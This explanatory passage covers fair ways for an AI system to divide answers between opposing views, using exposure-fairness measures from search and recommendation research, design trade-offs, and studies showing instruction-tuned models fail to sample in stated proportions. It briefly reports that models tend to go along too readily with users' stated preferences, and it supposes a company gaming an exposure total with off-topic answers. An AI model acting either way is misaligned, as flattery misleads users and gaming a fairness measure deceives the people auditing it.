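The worst mismatch is perfectly proportional, yet it is worse than always answering A for A supporters and no better for B supporters.

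A developer worried about echo chambers could produce the worst mismatch by trying to show as many users as possible the view they don't hold. With 30 B answers to give out, the developer would send them all to A supporters and give every B supporter an A answer. Users who wanted their assumptions tested might be grateful, but those who wanted advice based on their own values would not.

A system can be consistent with each user and proportional across the population if it draws an answer once for each user and keeps it, but about 42% of users will then always hear the opposite of their own view on car-free streets.

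### Amortized fairness in search

In search and recommendation, the method of Biega and colleagues, which shares out attention over many rankings, is known as **amortized fairness**, because a shortfall in one ranking can be paid back in a later one. They measure what is still owed by adding up the gaps between attention and relevance:

unfairness = |A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|

Aᵢ is the total attention that candidate i has received so far, and Rᵢ is the candidate's total relevance. The two equally suitable universities each have a relevance of 0.5 per ranking. If the first ranking gives them 0.8 and 0.2 of the attention, the unfairness is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If they swap places in the second ranking, each has a total attention of 1 and a total relevance of 1, so the unfairness falls to zero.

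Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, point out that a system could abuse a total like this by making up for candidates' lost exposure in searches where they don't belong. They therefore compare exposure within a single information need, and require equally relevant items to get the same exposure on average when people repeat the search. An AI company that kept one total for all topics would face the same temptation. It could make up for a shortage of B answers about car-free streets with B answers about parking permits, a topic fewer people may care about.

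Making a ranking fairer to the people being ranked can make it much less useful to the person searching. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to rank academic papers fairly for groups of authors while keeping the results useful. An entry that simply shuffled the papers did well on fairness to authors but scored lowest on usefulness to searchers.

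Random draws can also miss the intended proportions. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022) observe in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* that ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, whereas turning the coin over by hand each time always gives five. With a 70/30 split, ten independent draws produce exactly three Bs only about 27% of the time.

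Kletti and colleagues instead use balanced sequences, which spread each option evenly. With two options, the number of Bs in any two stretches of the same length differs by at most one. The ten-round order that Phragmén's rule produced has this property if it is repeated, because a B then comes up every third or fourth round. When Kletti and colleagues tested balanced sequences on two sets of search data, the sequences approached the target shares faster than random draws.

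### Fair on average, skewed for particular users

Totals for universities or authors don't show which users saw them. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, give the example of a job site with four candidates who are equally suited to all four jobs. Two candidates are men and two are women, and two jobs pay well and two pay badly. If the site shows the well-paid jobs only to men and the badly paid ones only to women, each job can still get a quarter of the exposure.

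To detect this, Wu and colleagues define six measures, which compare the exposure that each item should get with what it does get. The measures cover single items or groups of items, and single users, groups of users or everyone together. Two of them are enough for the 70/30 example. Let E be the probability that the system shows a particular user a particular view, and T the target for that user and view:

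individual measure = average over users and views of (E − T)²

all-users measure = average over views of (average over users of (E − T))²

Zero is the best possible score on both measures. The all-users measure averages before squaring, so giving one user too much of A can cancel out giving another too little. The individual measure squares before averaging, so these errors can't cancel out. A system that scores zero on the individual measure must also score zero on the other five, but the reverse doesn't hold.

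Suppose there are ten users, seven of whom support A and three B. The target could be a 70/30 mixture for everyone, or it could be each user's own view:

| System | All-users measure | Individual measure, target 70/30 for everyone | Individual measure, target each user's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw per response | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Matching each user's view | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Worst mismatch | 0 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
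| Always A | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The all-users measure doesn't distinguish between the first three systems. The individual measure does, but the ranking depends on the target. Matching is perfect if everyone should get their own view, but if everyone should get a 70/30 mixture, it is as bad as the worst mismatch and worse than always answering A. The formulas can show that a system misses its target for some users, but not which target is fair.

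The measures also use probabilities, so their values depend on when they are calculated. Before the system makes one lasting draw for each user, everyone has a 70/30 chance of getting A or B, and the individual measure for the first target is zero. After the draw, each user gets only A or only B, and that measure is about 0.21.

Wu and colleagues tested the six measures on film ratings from about 6,000 people. The individual measure generally had a low correlation with the others, so a system could do well on it and badly on another. Making the rankings more random reduced inequality but made the recommendations less relevant.

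*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists theoretical flaws in exposure measures, some of which give no weight to items that users did see. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) applies exposure fairness to the documents that a language model retrieves before it answers. Standard ranking left an average exposure gap of 42% over 80 trials. Ordinary random ranking reduced the gap only to 41%, while a random method meant to make the results representative reduced it to 4%.

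Researchers usually judge fairness to users by a different standard. According to *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), fairness to items is usually about exposure, whereas fairness to users means the system works equally well for all users. If an answer works well when it reflects the user's own view, independent 70/30 draws fail this test, because A supporters get such an answer 70% of the time and B supporters only 30%. *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (2023) defines the fairest solution for users as one in which each type of user consistently gets the item that benefits them most. In the 70/30 example, that would mean matching each answer to the user's view.

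### Five ways to divide the answers

A developer who wants to give B a share of the answers has at least five options:

| Design | Consistent for each user | Proportional across the population | Memory and personal data | Echo-chamber risk | Effect of regenerating an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw per response | No | Yes | None | Low | A new draw each time |
| One lasting draw per user | Yes | Yes, if there are many users | A way to recognise the user | High, though the view may not be the user's own | The same view again |
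| Quota within each user's history | Only if the system recognises repeated questions | Yes, if users ask enough questions | A record of past questions and answers | Low | Depends on whether it counts towards the quota |
| Matching each user's view | Yes, while the user's view stays the same | Only if both groups ask equally often | The user's view | High | The same view, unless the user states another |
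| Both views in every answer | Yes | Not by counting answers, though space can be proportional | None | Low | Both views again |

A fresh draw needs no information about anybody, but users can easily get around it. Someone who regenerates until their own view appears needs 1.4 tries on average if they support A and 3.3 if they support B. If everyone did this, the draw would become a slow form of matching that required more effort from minorities.

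Most people would probably give up sooner, which can upset the proportions. Suppose everyone who gets the opposing view tries once more and then accepts the result. A supporters end up with B 9% of the time, and B supporters end up with it 51% of the time. B's share of the final answers is:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.216

A single retry therefore reduces B's share from 30% to about 22%, even though every draw was 70/30. A company that counted every answer it generated would still find the intended mixture.

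A lasting draw prevents this as long as the user stays on the same account. Opening a second account or using the service without logging in would bring a new draw. The system needs no information about the user's opinions, because ordinary software can compute the draw from the account number and the topic, but it must classify rewordings of a question as the same topic. The design makes sense for a study that compares how consenting participants respond to different recommendations. For ordinary advice, it is hard to justify giving someone the same side for years because of one random number.

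A quota gives each user some of both views but needs the most detailed record. If regenerating a response draws the next card from a shuffled pack of seven As and three Bs, the user will reach a B by the eighth card. If it doesn't, they get the same view again. Quotas work best for small, separate choices for one person, such as which columnist to suggest each morning. They work badly for the café owner, whose letter and budget have to be consistent.

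Matching gives the café owner coherent advice, provided the system knows what the owner values. The record can reveal sensitive information, such as someone's politics or religion. Matching can also reinforce what the person already thinks. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) cites earlier findings that models tend to go along too readily with users' stated preferences. Wu and colleagues warn of a more serious danger in job recommendations, where a system that matched Black job seekers with Black-owned businesses and white job seekers with white employers would amount to "algorithmic segregation".

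An answer that presents both views avoids most of these problems and is the best default when there is room for it. If the user then wants a recommendation, the system can ask what matters to them and base its advice on that. This is still matching, but the user has seen the other side and chosen which values the system should use. That leaves random draws for cases where the system must choose one side, can't find out what the user values, and has no better reason to prefer either side.

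### Whether models can mix views on request

Three of the designs depend on producing views in set proportions, and instructions alone usually don't achieve this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the percentages, it chose B every time. It correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it.

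Reasoning about the odds doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and Zhang gave five models a practical genetics task in which the best policy was to choose gene A 40% of the time and gene B 60%. All five worked this out, then chose B nearly every time.

The strength of a model's preference for one answer explains why a higher temperature helps so little. If g is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities and t is the temperature, the odds in favour of the likelier answer are:

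odds = e^(g ÷ t)

For some of the targets that Jang and colleagues tested, the gap was about 14, so the odds are more than a million to one at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, they are still about 1,100 to one. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of nearly 17, which would probably ruin the rest of the text.

The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability a model puts on the wrong answers, so a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has an error of 0.3. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the average error over five targets rose from 0.24 before assistant training to 0.44 after the last stage. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on another model.

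Developers can train the ability back in. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small model answer each prompt 64 times and gave each answer this reward:

reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other 63 answers)

If the target for A is 70% but 90% of the other answers are A, another A gets a reward of 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4, while a B gets 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.4. The model so learns to give B more often until the shares are close to the target. Arabi and colleagues trained it on survey results and on coloured balls in an urn, with the proportions stated in the prompt. On new prompts of the same kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance alone would cause. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about two points.

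The survey and urn prompts offered at most six answers, but a reply about car-free streets can take countless forms. Arabi and colleagues name free-form text as the next step.

If ordinary code makes the draw instead, it needs an estimate of how opinion divides, which a model could provide. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, Jang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o for the distribution directly gave an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models describe a population's answers more accurately than they simulate them. But on a two-option question, an error of 0.22 would put the estimate of B's 30% share at either 8% or 52%, so a recent survey would be a safer source when one exists.

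Jang and colleagues got more variety from a model in another way, by changing the order of the options and the wording of the question from one call to the next. This reduced the simulated survey's error by 21%, because different wordings led the model to different fixed answers.

Real users create the same kind of variation without meaning to. A model may give one answer to everyone who uses the same words and another to people who phrase the question differently. If supporters of A and B tend to use different words, or different languages, their phrasing could determine which view they hear. An auditor who repeats one question a thousand times would miss this, and would need to collect the wordings each group uses to detect it.
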